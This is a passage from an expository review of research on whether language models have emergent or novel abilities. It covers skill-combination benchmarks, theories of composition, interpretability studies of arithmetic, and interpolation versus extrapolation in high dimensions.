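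The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because its practice set had about 200 million tokens of mathematics, enough that the models may have learned new methods instead of using ones they already had. On two harder benchmarks, MMLU Pro and the most difficult part of MATH, practice reduced the newer models' advantage by only 19% and 33%. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that their practice questions were a poor match. MMLU Pro has ten options per question, while most of the practice questions had four. When they cut MMLU Pro to four options, the remaining difference was no longer significant. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) recommends making equal practice a standard part of benchmarking.

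A model may also have learned a fact only partly, so that it can use the fact in one task format but not in another. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked facts through a model's pretraining. The model became competent at completing sentences after 70,000 steps and at multiple choice after 99,000, but at verifying statements only in the third stage of pretraining. Of the facts that first appeared in some other format, 72% appeared in multiple choice by the step the researchers expected, but only 32% did so in sentence completion.

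### Using practice to predict a jump

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found the same shift and used it for forecasting. They trained intermediate versions of the OpenLLaMA models on a task and found that scores began to rise at a higher pretraining loss, which means in weaker models. More practice examples moved the threshold further. They described the loss $E$ at which the rise begins as a function of the number of examples $D$:

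$$E(D) = k(\log D)^{a} + b$$

The constants $k$, $a$ and $b$ come from fitting the curve to models that have been trained on the task. Setting $D$ to the small number of examples in a prompt then predicts when a model will succeed without that training. Using only versions of a 3-billion-parameter model, nearly all of which scored at or near chance, Snell and colleagues correctly predicted where larger models would begin to succeed on four benchmarks. For MMLU and GSM8K, they could predict this point at about four times the training computation of the models they used, but for the other two benchmarks, which test common sense and grammar, at only about twice.

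This partly provides the forecast that Wei had said was missing, though only over a short range. Snell and colleagues contrast it with OpenAI's forecasts, which extended a thousandfold ahead but covered tasks on which smaller models were already improving. They also predicted that Llama 2 would begin to solve a difficult set of programming problems at around 325 billion parameters, but nobody could check this because the largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion.

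The shift seems to suggest that the smaller models had the ability all along, but Snell and colleagues leave this open. Task training might reveal an existing skill, or it might speed up a change that further pretraining would have caused later. They often saw the shift with only a few hundred examples, which can't have taught a model much about the 57 subjects in MMLU, though that many worked problems could plausibly teach some of the arithmetic routines in GSM8K. They also compared two OpenLLaMA series that differed only in their pretraining text, and one began to succeed on MMLU earlier than the other, so better text can also lower the threshold.

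### Reasoning models

Lu and colleagues tested models from 2023 or earlier. Developers have since built reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering. These models are trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. A test that removes everything after pretraining can't show what this later training adds. Lu and colleagues also predicted that increasing model size alone was unlikely to produce reasoning abilities. Even if they were right, that prediction doesn't cover reasoning models, because developers changed the training as well as the size.

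Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues argue that two early reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, still extrapolate from their data. They cite findings that both models do worse on altered versions of familiar tasks, and that reasoning models still make things up. They add that written steps can improve a model's answers even when the steps are wrong, which suggests that the steps guide the model towards a solution but aren't always the reasoning behind it. These findings show that the early reasoning models shared some weaknesses with earlier models, but reinforcement learning could still have given them new skills.

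It is also unclear what Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues would accept as a counterexample. They don't count a skill as general reasoning if developers specifically trained the model for it, and give the example of a program that plays chess better than people. By that standard, a model that solved hard mathematical problems after reinforcement learning on mathematics would not refute them. To do so, it would have to succeed at a kind of task that had been shown to be absent from every stage of its training.

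## The case that combining learned skills produces new abilities

A model's training data may include many metaphors and many syllogisms but no syllogism about sewing that contains a metaphor. If the model can write one, it has done something that no training document demonstrated. Several researchers think this happens constantly, because even a modest list of skills allows more combinations than a training corpus could contain. Rogers describes much the same process when she suggests that models blend patterns that appeared separately in their training data, but she takes it as a reason to doubt that the ability is new.

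### How many combinations fit in a corpus

Suppose there are 1,000 skills that a writer might use. The number of ways to choose five of them is

$$\binom{1000}{5} \approx 8.25 \times 10^{12}$$

This is still below the 15 trillion tokens in Llama 3.1's training data. But if each group of five can appear in a passage on any of 100 topics, the total becomes $8.25 \times 10^{14}$, about 55 times the number of tokens.

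Comparing the number of combinations with the number of tokens is crude, because a passage takes many tokens but may show more than five skills. If the corpus consisted of 100-token passages, each on one of the topics and using ten skills, every passage would cover 252 groups of five skills. Even if no group were repeated on the same topic, the corpus would cover less than 5% of the combinations.

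If there are that many skills, most combinations are missing from the training data. This doesn't show that any particular combination is missing. Writers don't choose skills and topics at random, and some combinations, such as metaphor and exaggeration in a passage about love, must occur often. A model that succeeded on 3% of randomly chosen combinations might have seen all of those in training. We can conclude that some successes were new only if the model's success rate is higher than the share of combinations that appear in its training data.

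The calculation also doesn't show that unseen combinations differ in kind from seen ones. "The purple tractor apologised to the dentist" is probably a new sentence, but nobody would credit a model with a new ability for writing it.

### From lower loss to larger groups of skills

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) try to explain why a model would become competent at combinations of skills it hasn't seen. They model language as a set of passages and a set of skills, and link each passage to the skills a reader needs to understand it. Their example is a sentence from the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." To work out who "they" are, a reader has to understand pronouns, causes and something about permits and protests. A multiple-choice question, such as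 who feared violence, can test whether a model has understood the sentence.

Some of a model's loss is unavoidable, since a writer could have continued the text in several ways. The rest, called excess loss, comes from the model's mistakes. Under the scaling law that Arora and Goyal use, a model with ten times the parameters and ten times the training text has roughly half the excess loss.

Arora and Goyal assume that the model's average loss on the questions, $\delta$, closely follows its excess loss. If we count a loss of at least 1/2 on a passage as a mistake, the model makes mistakes on at most a fraction $2\delta$ of passages. They also assume that each passage draws its skills at random. Whichever passages the model gets wrong, its mistakes then almost certainly can't be frequent for too many skills at once. For example, if every passage needs eight skills and the model makes mistakes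 on 10% of passages, their theorem guarantees that for at least 80% of skills, the model makes mistakes on no more than 31% of the passages that need that skill.

Joining passages into bundles of $k'$ extends the theorem to groups of $k'$ skills. The loss on a bundle is $k'$ times the loss on one passage. A model that has reduced its loss from $\delta$ to $\delta/k'$ therefore does as well on bundles as it did on single passages, and the theorem gives it the same guarantee for groups of $k'$ skills that it had for single skills. Since a tenfold increase in scale halves the excess loss, it doubles the group size. Three such increases take a model from single skills to groups of eight.

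In one illustration, there are 10,000 skills, and a model becomes good at single skills after training on 10 billion tokens. A larger model trained on 10 trillion tokens would be good at using most groups of eight skills together. There are more than $10^{27}$ such groups, so the model can have seen only a tiny fraction of them in training.

This argument relies mainly on the scaling law. If almost every new passage mixes skills in a way the model hasn't seen, and the model's loss on new passages keeps falling, then it must be handling unseen mixtures. This is a good point that is easy to miss if one equates low loss with good memory. But the theory doesn't explain how a network combines skills, and it leaves the meaning of "combining" undefined by design. The bundles may also join unrelated passages, so a model can do well on a bundle by getting two separate things right, without using two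 skills together.

The assumption of random mixing is doubtful too. Legal writing and love poetry each use their own cluster of skills, and the more that skills cluster, the fewer unseen combinations a model has to handle. Finally, the guarantee covers only text from the same distribution as the training data, so even the new combinations would be of the sort that people ordinarily write.

### Asking models for random combinations

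In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) turned the idea into a test. They listed 101 language skills with Wikipedia entries, such as metaphor, red herring and modus ponens (arguing from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q"), and 100 fairly rare topics. For each question they drew $k$ skills and one topic at random, then asked a model for a passage about the topic that used all $k$ skills in at most $k-1$ sentences. The prompt defined each skill and gave an example.

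When asked to write a passage about duelling that used four skills, GPT-4 called the duel a "dance with steel" and victory "as certain as an object's fall to the ground", using metaphor and everyday physics. The researchers took the test themselves and needed over seven minutes for each four-skill question.

GPT-4 also did the grading. An answer got full marks only if it showed every skill, stayed on topic, made sense and kept to the length limit. Each model had three attempts at each combination, and only the best one counted. The strict version gave no credit for a skill that the model mentioned by name, and it left out the 17 most common skills. The table gives the share of combinations that got full marks.

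| Model and version | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, standard | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |
| GPT-4, strict | 95% | 66% | 48% | 12% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, standard | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, strict | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| Llama 2 70B, standard | 28% | 2% | 0% | not tested | not tested |
| Llama 2 70B, strict | 22% | 0% | 0% | not tested | not tested |

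Yu and colleagues argue that GPT-4's scores go beyond the behaviour of a "stochastic parrot". Emily Bender and colleagues coined that phrase in 2021 for a system that strings together pieces of language it has seen, without reference to meaning. Here the simple counting argument is no help. With 101 skills and 100 topics there are about 7.9 billion combinations of five skills and a topic, which is fewer than the number of sentences in a large corpus. The researchers therefore estimated how often a typical combination should occur:

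$$p_s^{\,k}\; p_t\; L$$

Here $p_s$ is the average share of passages that show a given skill, $p_t$ is the average share on a given topic, and $L$ is the number of sentences in the corpus. From samples of RedPajama, an open dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens, they estimated that these are at most 0.0144, 0.0022 and 50 billion, respectively. With four skills, the formula allows nearly five occurrences of each combination, so success would not show that a combination was new. With five, it allows at most 0.07, so no more than 7% of combinations should be in the corpus. GPT-4 succeeded on 12%, so some of the combinations it produced were probably new. With six, the limit is 0.1% and GPT-4 succeeded on 8%, so nearly all of the combinations it produced were probably new.

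The five-skill result is fragile because GPT-4's training data, which OpenAI hasn't disclosed, may be much larger than RedPajama. For 2 trillion tokens, the estimate rises to 11%, barely below GPT-4's score. The six-skill result is stronger, since even 15 trillion tokens would raise the estimate only to about 1.2%. But the formula assumes that skills occur independently of one another, which the researchers could check only for pairs. They also measured frequencies in three-sentence passages, though an answer with six skills could have five sentences, and longer passages are more likely to contain a given combination.

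The grading is also open to some doubt. Five language researchers graded a sample, and their grades differed from each other about as much as GPT-4's differed from their average, but they were less likely than the machine graders to judge that an answer made sense. A passage can meet six requirements in five sentences and still be fairly bad prose. Still, GPT-4 was probably combining skills in ways that weren't in its training data, which copying can't explain.

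### Learning to combine from examples

If combining skills is itself something a model can learn, practice with small combinations should help with larger ones. Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) tested this on two small models in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* They trained the models on about 14,000 passages by GPT-4 that had earned full marks, each using one, two or three skills. The passages with two or three skills used only literary and rhetorical ones. Other skills, including logic, common sense and theory of mind, appeared only one at a time. The researchers then asked the models to combine these other skills, on topics that were not in the training passages.

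| Model and training | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, before training | 28% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| Trained on single skills | 43% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| Trained on one to three skills | 78% | 37% | 9% | 2% |
| Mistral 7B, before training | 48% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| Trained on single skills | 64% | 20% | 5% | 4% |
| Trained on one to three skills | 86% | 49% | 26% | 13% |

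Training on single skills made Llama much better at using one skill but barely helped it combine three or more. The same training helped Mistral somewhat, so part of that model's improvement came from knowing the individual skills better and the rest from practice in combining them. GPT-4 had both written the training passages and graded the answers, so the researchers had Claude 3 Opus regrade Llama's answers. Its grades were higher overall but showed the same pattern.

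Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models learned a "meta-skill" that let them combine skills they had not practised together. This goes further than Arora and Goyal's theory, in which a model can combine only as many skills as appear together in a training passage. Going from three skills to five is also literally extrapolation, at least relative to the practice passages.

But the skills were held out only from this last stage of training. Web text surely contains many passages that combine logic with common sense, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that the models were already better at combining these skills than the literary ones, because their scores on them were higher. Some of the improvement may also come from learning what the test requires, in this case fitting a list of devices into very few sentences, as with the practice on exam questions that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues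 gave their models. Zhao and colleagues also ran each experiment only once and concede that the two sets of skills are "near relatives".

### Why combined abilities can appear suddenly

Combining skills could also explain abrupt jumps in performance in a way that doesn't depend on how researchers score the answers. If a task requires several skills at once, a model that has most of them may still fail it completely.

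Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, observed this in small diffusion models, which generate images. Each picture showed a circle or triangle that was red or blue and large or small. The researchers trained a model on four of the eight combinations and then asked it for the others. The model first learned the combinations it had been shown, then those that differed from them in one feature. Around the 40th pass through the data, it suddenly began to produce small blue triangles, which differed from every training picture in at least two features. It had learned shape and size early, but its slower learning of colour had delayed this ability.

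They describe the effect with a simple formula. Suppose a task needs $n$ skills, and at each step of training a model has a probability $p$ of acquiring any skill it still lacks. If the skills are independent and the model never forgets one, the probability that it has all of them after $t$ steps is

$$P = \left(1-(1-p)^t\right)^n$$

With $p$ at 5%, this gives:

| Training steps | Task needing 1 skill | Task needing 5 skills | Task needing 10 skills |
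|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% | 11% | 1% |
| 40 | 87% | 50% | 25% |
| 60 | 95% | 79% | 62% |

Between steps 20 and 40, the chance of having any one skill rises by about a third, while the chance of having all ten rises more than twentyfold. The chance of having every skill a task needs reaches 50% at about step 53 for a task with ten skills and at about step 97 for one with a hundred, so harder tasks don't lag far behind. A model that is slowly learning its last few basic skills could therefore gain many combined abilities in a short time.

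The arithmetic resembles the $p^L$ argument of Schaeffer and colleagues, but their $L$ was the length of the answer. A task can need several skills even if its answer is a single letter, so this account could explain some of the jumps on multiple-choice tests that $p^L$ can't. Okawa and colleagues also disagree with Schaeffer and colleagues about which metric is misleading. They plotted an additive score, which gives credit for each correct feature, and called its smooth rise deceptive because the model still couldn't draw the picture. A developer who could measure the separate skills might still be able to predict the jump.

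They offer this as a partial explanation for large models and warn against applying their results directly. The jumps they saw occurred while training one small image model, not between models of different sizes, and nobody has a list of the skills that a benchmark like MMLU requires. The model could also produce pictures it had never seen only if its data let it learn the features separately. When the training pictures linked size to shape and colour, it drew small triangles where it should have drawn small circles, and further training on the missing combinations didn't fix this.

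### Facts that no document states

In Skill-Mix, the prompt lists the skills to combine. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can combine pieces of information during training without being told that they belong together. They trained a language model on documents that gave only the distances between an unnamed city and various known cities. Afterwards, the model could identify the city as Paris and use this to answer other questions about it, without examples in the prompt or written-out reasoning.

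In other experiments, models trained only on the results of individual coin flips could identify whether the coin was biased. Models trained only on a function's input-output pairs could define the function and compute its inverse. These inferences were unreliable, though, particularly with smaller models and more complicated facts.

The model discovered less in the Paris case than it seems to have, because it had already read a great deal about Paris in pretraining and only needed to match the distances. The coin is a better example because no document mentioned whether it was biased, and the model could learn this only from the whole set of flips. Treutlein and colleagues were interested in safety, because a model may still work out a dangerous fact from hints in other documents after developers delete every document that states it.

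The result matters differently for Rogers and Luccioni's argument. The answer was plainly based on the training documents, so the ability had supporting data. But someone who searched those documents for the answer wouldn't find it, so failing to find an answer in the training data doesn't rule out that the model derived it from that data.

### Invented languages

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) designed tasks in which familiar patterns of text lead to the wrong answer. They described the rules of invented languages in plain English, gave no examples of correct output, and ran each task 50 times on GPT-4o, OLMo, a base version of Llama, and Qwen with and without written reasoning.

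One set of tasks involved letter pairs that are rare in English. When the prompt listed the pairs but asked for an ordinary English story, they made up a median of 0.2% of the letter pairs in GPT-4o's output. When the prompt described them as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it, the share was 57%, so their presence in the prompt alone couldn't explain their use. In another task, models had to add an irrelevant second verb to each verb and mark it with "-qw". When told that the two verbs should be unrelated in meaning, every model chose less similar verb pairs.

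The hardest tasks were translations between invented languages. One combined about 15 rules, and the same endings marked different tenses in the two languages, so "-qw" meant past in one language and future in the other. All the models came closer to the correct answer than random strings would. The other task had about 17 rules, and its correct answer consisted mostly of digits and punctuation marks, none of which appeared in the prompt. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, Qwen with written reasoning had a median of 0.65 and occasionally matched the answer key exactly. GPT-4o came next with 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored 0.

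This is good evidence against the view that models rely only on which words tend to occur near each other. Zimmerman and colleagues call this view the strong stochastic parrot hypothesis, and they set out to refute only that view. They don't claim that the models reason, and they accept that one could describe everything the models did as pattern matching if patterns can be abstract enough.

This result doesn't refute Rogers and Luccioni's argument, because they don't limit the relevant training data to word statistics. The researchers who ran the experiment searched eight large corpora for 19 strings from their prompts and answers and found only one, in unrelated contexts, so it's unlikely that the models had seen these particular languages. But word endings that mark tense, substitution codes and hobbyists' invented languages are well documented on the web, and a model could have learned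 from them how such rules work. The sharp drop on the last task also suggests that most of the models depended on familiar forms, even when they had a full description of the rules.

### General procedures and bags of heuristics

We can't tell from scores how a model handled a new combination. It might have a procedure that works for every case, or a collection of shortcuts that happen to cover that one. To find out, researchers have looked inside networks, mostly in studies of arithmetic, where it is clear what a general procedure would be.

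The clearest example of a model learning a procedure comes from modular addition. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of all possible pairs to add numbers modulo 113, where sums wrap around to 0 at 113. At first it memorised those pairs and failed on the rest, but after much more training it solved nearly all the rest too. The researchers found from its weights that the network represented each number as an angle on each of several circles, as on a clock face, added the two angles on each circle, and picked the answer that fitted all the circles. When they removed the components that encoded these circles, performance collapsed.

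Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for something similar in four language models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, and found what they call a "bag of heuristics". Individual neurons respond to simple patterns in the numbers and make certain answers more likely. For 47 + 36, one neuron might raise the probability of answers between 80 and 90, and another might raise the probability of answers ending in 3. Neither neuron computes the sum, but their combined effect favours 83. Most of the models' accuracy came from many such neurons acting together in no particular order.

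The line between the circles as real understanding and the heuristics as a trick is blurry. The bag of heuristics can correctly answer sums the model has never read, rather than only recalling memorised ones. It too combines simple patterns to do something that none of them does alone. And the small network had seen all 113 numbers in training, so its general procedure was tested only on new pairs of familiar numbers. In practice, the two should fail in different places. A procedure works wherever its rule applies, while heuristics work only where enough of them overlap and may fail on longer or more unusual numbers.

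We also can't tell from these studies which kind of mechanism models use for Skill-Mix or the invented languages, because nobody has examined a model's internals in comparable detail while it performs those tasks. Nikankin and colleagues studied sums that models answered immediately, so their result may not hold for a model that writes out its working and can carry digits one at a time.

### What the two sides disagree about

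Much of this disagreement is about what it means to go beyond the training data. Arora and Goyal mean that the data lacked the combination of skills the model used. Rogers and Luccioni say that nobody has shown models going beyond their data, meaning that the data may have contained the individual skills. Both can be right about the same answer, since a model does something new in almost every paragraph by the first standard but may never do so by the second. Neither side thinks that models only copy, and neither has found an ability built from nothing.

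Researchers disagree about how far recombination can go. Putting a metaphor and a red herring in the same paragraph is a new combination of a familiar kind, because writers often use rhetorical devices together. If models can make only familiar kinds of combination, their data limits their abilities in an important sense, however many new examples they produce. But we can infer much less about their abilities from their data if they can also learn to combine skills in ways the data never illustrated.

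The existing experiments mostly change which skills are combined and keep the kind of combination the same. The hardest translation task probably comes closest to testing a new kind, and one model did fairly well on it while most of the others failed. A better test would remove every example of some kind of combination from a model's training, keep the separate skills, and check whether the model could still combine them that way, either immediately or after reinforcement learning that rewarded success. The experimenters would first have to define what makes two combinations the same kind, which neither side has done.

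## What similarity to training data could mean

Much of the dispute over emergent abilities is about how similar the training data must be to a test item before a model's success on that item no longer counts as new. Many abilities qualify as new if only near-identical text counts as similar, but almost none do if any text that could help counts.

### The translation ladder

Rogers's (2025) question about GPT-3's English-to-French translation can take three forms, each removing more of the training data. The first removes the parallel texts, the second also removes the translated word lists, and the third removes all French.

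| What the data lacks | What could still teach translation | Who would call success new |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Parallel texts | Wei and colleagues, if smaller models fail |
| Parallel texts | Word lists, and text in each language | Probably Arora and Goyal as well |
| Word lists too | Text in each language | Disputed |
| All French | The prompt, and related languages | Everyone |

Wei and colleagues' definition of emergence doesn't depend on how closely a task resembles the training data, because it compares models of different sizes. Their further condition, that the trainer never specified the ability, can hold even for a model that read thousands of translations while learning to predict text. This example is realistic, as researchers later found passages paired with their translations in PaLM's training data.

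In the next case, the training data contains the word lists and the French text, but no document uses them together to translate a sentence. Arora and Goyal would probably accept this as a new ability. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues would probably say that the prompt led the model to adapt what it had learned, which falls short of general reasoning. For Rogers and Luccioni, the word lists alone would be training evidence that the model could have relied on.

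The difficult case is a model trained on plenty of English and French but on nothing that connects them. The two languages still share names, numbers and words such as "nation", and people write about the same events in both. *Similarity All The Way Up* (Rakshit, Goldberg and Conklin, 2026) reports that developers increasingly train multilingual models without parallel data. Training such a model on a task in one language often improves its performance on that task in others. One could call this transfer new, because no document demonstrated the connection, or learned, because the two bodies of text have similar structures. Rogers and Luccioni's wording suggests the second answer, but they don't discuss the case.

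Removing more training data doesn't always make a better test of the same ability. If a model's training data contained no French, everyone would call a correct translation into French new, but nobody should expect one. A person who had never encountered French couldn't translate into it either, so we would learn little about language models from a failure. If the prompt supplied a French grammar and dictionary, the experiment would test learning from instructions, like Zimmerman and colleagues' experiments with invented languages.

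### Five measures applied to one word problem

The ladder deals with whole categories of data. To judge a single test question, researchers need a way to measure how similar it is to a training text. Consider this invented problem: "A ferry leaves port with 48 passengers. At the first island, 19 get off and 7 get on. How many are on board?" The answer is 36. There are at least five ways to look for similar training texts:

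- **Shared word sequences:** the text contains some of the same runs of, say, eight consecutive words.
- **Distance between embeddings:** an embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network produces to represent a text. Texts with related meanings tend to get similar lists, so researchers can treat the lists as positions in space and measure how far apart they are.
- **Same solution method:** the text subtracts one number and then adds another.
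- **Same task type:** the text is an arithmetic word problem.
- **Same abstract structure:** a quantity loses one part and gains another, and the reader has to find the result.

Each measure produces false positives, which are texts that score as similar but would hardly help a model solve the problem, and false negatives, which are texts that score as different but could teach the solution.

| Measure | False positive | False negative |
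|---|---|---|
| Shared word sequences | The same story, ending with "How old is the captain?" | "Of forty-eight people aboard, nineteen went ashore and seven joined, which made thirty-six" |
| Distance between embeddings | A ferry company's advice on boarding at island stops | A baker's record of 48 loaves, 19 sold, 7 more baked and 36 left |
| Same solution method | Bare sums such as 85 − 31 + 4, which don't teach that "get off" means subtract | "12 more people got off than got on, so 48 − 12 = 36" |
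| Same task type | A problem about the speed of a train | A bus driver's log of passengers, with running totals |
| Same abstract structure | A description, without numbers, of a lake that shrinks in summer and refills in autumn | A ferry has 36 passengers after 19 get off and 7 get on, and the reader must find how many it started with |

These are guesses about what would help a model. To check them, someone would have to train one model with the text and another without it.

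Searching for shared word sequences takes little compute, but it misses semantic duplicates, which teach a solution in different words. Researchers have found many of these in real training data. Looser measures catch more of them but also match more irrelevant text. For example, almost any record of gains and losses has the same abstract structure as the ferry problem, so a corpus of trillions of tokens is certain to contain a match.

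In *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*, Yauney and colleagues (2023) tested how well the simpler measures of similarity predict performance. They compared benchmarks with pretraining data by their words, their embeddings, and how well a language model predicted the text. When they gave a Pythia model one task in several languages, it did better in the languages that were more similar to its mostly English training data. But similarity didn't explain the differences in its performance across a selection of BIG-Bench tasks. They conclude that people often use similarity to explain performance after the fact, but that this explanation is misleading.

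*LMD3* (2024) gives more reason for optimism, suggesting that the right measure could explain a significant part of the variation in performance. But a measure may work for one model and not another. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) examined how well models trained on a task in one language did on it in another. For African languages missing from the pretraining data, a measure based on embeddings correlated with performance at 0.44 in one model and 0.09 in another.

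### Interpolation as geometry

The claim that models merely interpolate can be made precise with a convex hull. The convex hull of a set of points $x_1, \dots, x_N$ contains every weighted average of them:

$$\text{Hull}(X) = \left\{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i x_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i = 1\right\}$$

For pins on a board, the convex hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. In the geometric sense, a model interpolates when a new case falls inside the convex hull of its training data and extrapolates when the case falls outside.

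Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that with more than about 100 dimensions, new cases almost never fall inside the convex hull of the training data, which is the smallest convex region containing every training example. A picture, for example, is a point with one dimension for each number that describes it. If a new picture is brighter at one pixel than every training picture is at that pixel, it is outside the hull, so each extra dimension adds another way to fall outside.

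Another reason is that most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies near its boundary, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) illustrates. The outermost 5% of the radius contains about 10% of a disc's area, but 99.4% of the volume of a 100-dimensional ball. Nearly every new point therefore lies close to the edge, with few training points beyond it.

Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about points drawn evenly from a ball with $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, the probability that a new point falls inside the hull of $N$ earlier ones approaches 1 if $N$ is greater than

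$$\frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

and approaches 0 if $N$ is smaller. For 100 dimensions, this threshold is about 11 trillion points. Even a tiny colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions.

They found the same pattern in a network's embeddings of photographs. They compared test pictures with a million training pictures, using only some of the embeddings' 512 dimensions. With 10 dimensions, 90% of the test pictures fell inside the hull of the training pictures. With 20 dimensions, 26% did, and with 30, only 1% did.

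Balestriero and colleagues conclude that current models nearly always extrapolate, and that whether an input lies inside the convex hull of the training data is a poor guide to how well a model will handle it. If they are right, models do not only interpolate in this sense. But this is not evidence that models have new abilities, because recognising one more photograph of an ordinary cat would also count as extrapolation.

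*The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) predicts that language models will fail catastrophically when asked to generate scientific data outside the hull of their training examples, and uses this to explain a failure on an experiment with an electrical circuit. The prediction may be reasonable for an experiment described by a few settings, such as voltage and resistance. But for text or images with hundreds of dimensions, it would predict failure almost everywhere, including on tasks that models do well.

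### Interpolation on a learned surface

François Chollet uses "interpolation" in a different sense, which he explains in his textbook *Deep Learning with Python* with handwritten digits. Almost all possible arrangements of pixels look like noise, and the ones that look like digits form a connected, much lower-dimensional surface, or manifold. Averaging the pixels of two digits usually produces something that isn't a digit, but moving along the surface gradually changes one digit into another through pictures that all look like digits. Chollet argues that deep learning works by approximating such surfaces and interpolating along them. It can therefore handle new cases close to familiar ones if the training data covers the surface densely, but it can't handle radically new situations as people do.

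Balestriero and colleagues anticipated the objection that data lies on a simple surface. They showed that new points can still fall outside the hull even when the data lies on a one-dimensional curve, because what matters is how many dimensions the curve winds through. For example, a point halfway along a semicircle is between its ends along the curve, but it is not on the straight line that joins them.

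In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) compressed the activity of the last hidden layer in small networks that classified digits or photographs. Reducing it from 128 dimensions to between four and eight preserved the networks' accuracy, and in this compressed space most of the test pictures fell inside the convex hull of the training examples. Accuracy was related to how close test pictures were to training examples, but had no obvious relationship with the proportion inside the hull. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) reports something similar for a model that writes programs, which occasionally solved tasks outside its training range when there was a very close training example.

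In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) says both sides are probably right, because a prediction can be extrapolation from the convex hull of the training data and still be close to interpolation on the data manifold. This seems correct, but it means researchers have to choose a representation before asking whether a model interpolated.

In an experiment that Freeborn describes, Gary Marcus trained a small network to return whatever number it received, using only even numbers. It worked on other even numbers but failed on odd ones. Whether this is a failure to interpolate depends on how the numbers are represented. On a number line, 7 lies between 6 and 8, so returning it would be interpolation. If the network receives numbers in binary, every even number ends in 0 and every odd number ends in 1. The network has never seen a 1 in the last place, so 7 lies outside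 the convex hull of its training data.

Measuring similarity in a representation the model learned risks circular reasoning. Suppose a model places the ferry problem close to the baker's record. One could say that it solved the ferry problem because it had seen something similar, but the two are similar only because the model learned to ignore boats and bread. Learning to ignore such details may be the ability in question. For example, placing numbers on circles was a large part of how Nanda and colleagues' network learned modular addition.

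Chollet's account does make predictions. In a later chapter of *Deep Learning with Python*, he describes language models as databases that can interpolate between the patterns they store, and says their success depends on how familiar a problem is, regardless of its difficulty. His example is addition, where he says they are about 70% accurate, and more accurate with common digits. Models have since done far better. A defender could reply that developers have added training data that covers these cases, and Chollet says more than 25,000 people work full time correcting models' failures. That may explain some of the improvement, but one would have to check the data before counting it in favour of his account.

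### Exemplar models from psychology

Psychologists have been using similarity to predict people's judgements for decades. In an exemplar model, a person classifies a new item by comparing it with remembered examples. The influence of each example typically falls off exponentially with its distance $d$ from the new item. In a simple version, the probability that someone calls an animal a dog is

$$P(\text{dog}) = \frac{\sum_{\text{dogs}} e^{-d}}{\sum_{\text{dogs}} e^{-d} + \sum_{\text{cats}} e^{-d}}$$

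If an animal is at a distance of 1 from the one dog a person remembers and 3 from the one cat, the model predicts that the person will say "dog" about 88% of the time. The person needn't have seen the animal before or know any rule that separates dogs from cats.

These models show that similarity can be a proper scientific explanation. A psychologist can estimate the distances between items separately, for example from how often people confuse two of them, and then use those distances to predict how people will classify a third. The results can contradict this prediction, which isn't possible when someone sees a correct answer and only then says that the person must have remembered something similar.

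Rakshit and colleagues apply this tradition to whole languages. They gave 12 language models sentences in 38 Indo-European languages and measured how similarly each model represented any two of the languages. The family tree they built from these similarities largely agreed with one based on shared vocabulary. Hindi and Urdu were grouped together despite their different scripts, so the models weren't relying only on matching characters. Some groupings were odd, such as a recurring pairing of Greek with Welsh.

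Among eight of the models, those with trees closer to the reference tree tended to do better on XNLI, which tests whether a model can recognise, in many languages, that one sentence follows from another. The correlation was significant for two of the three ways of comparing trees. This is some evidence that models generalise through learned similarity, but training on more languages could improve both the tree and the score. The study also compares models with each other, so it can't show whether a particular test question was close to a model's training data.

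### Why the data don't settle what a model learns

Even a perfect measure of similarity would leave something unexplained. Reizinger and colleagues trained a small transformer on strings such as "ab", "aabb" and "aaabbb". Each string follows two rules: it has equal numbers of a's and b's, and no "a" comes after a "b". They then gave the model beginnings that already broke the second rule, such as "abaa", and checked whether it still followed the first. Completing the string as "abaabb" would follow the first rule, because it has three of each letter.

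The training data can't determine the right continuation of "abaa", because that string never appears in it. A model could continue it in any way and still score perfectly on ordinary test strings. Yet the trained models balanced the letters in 43.7% of cases, averaged over 20 runs, compared with none before training. Reizinger and colleagues attribute this to inductive biases, which are features of a network's design and training that favour some solutions.

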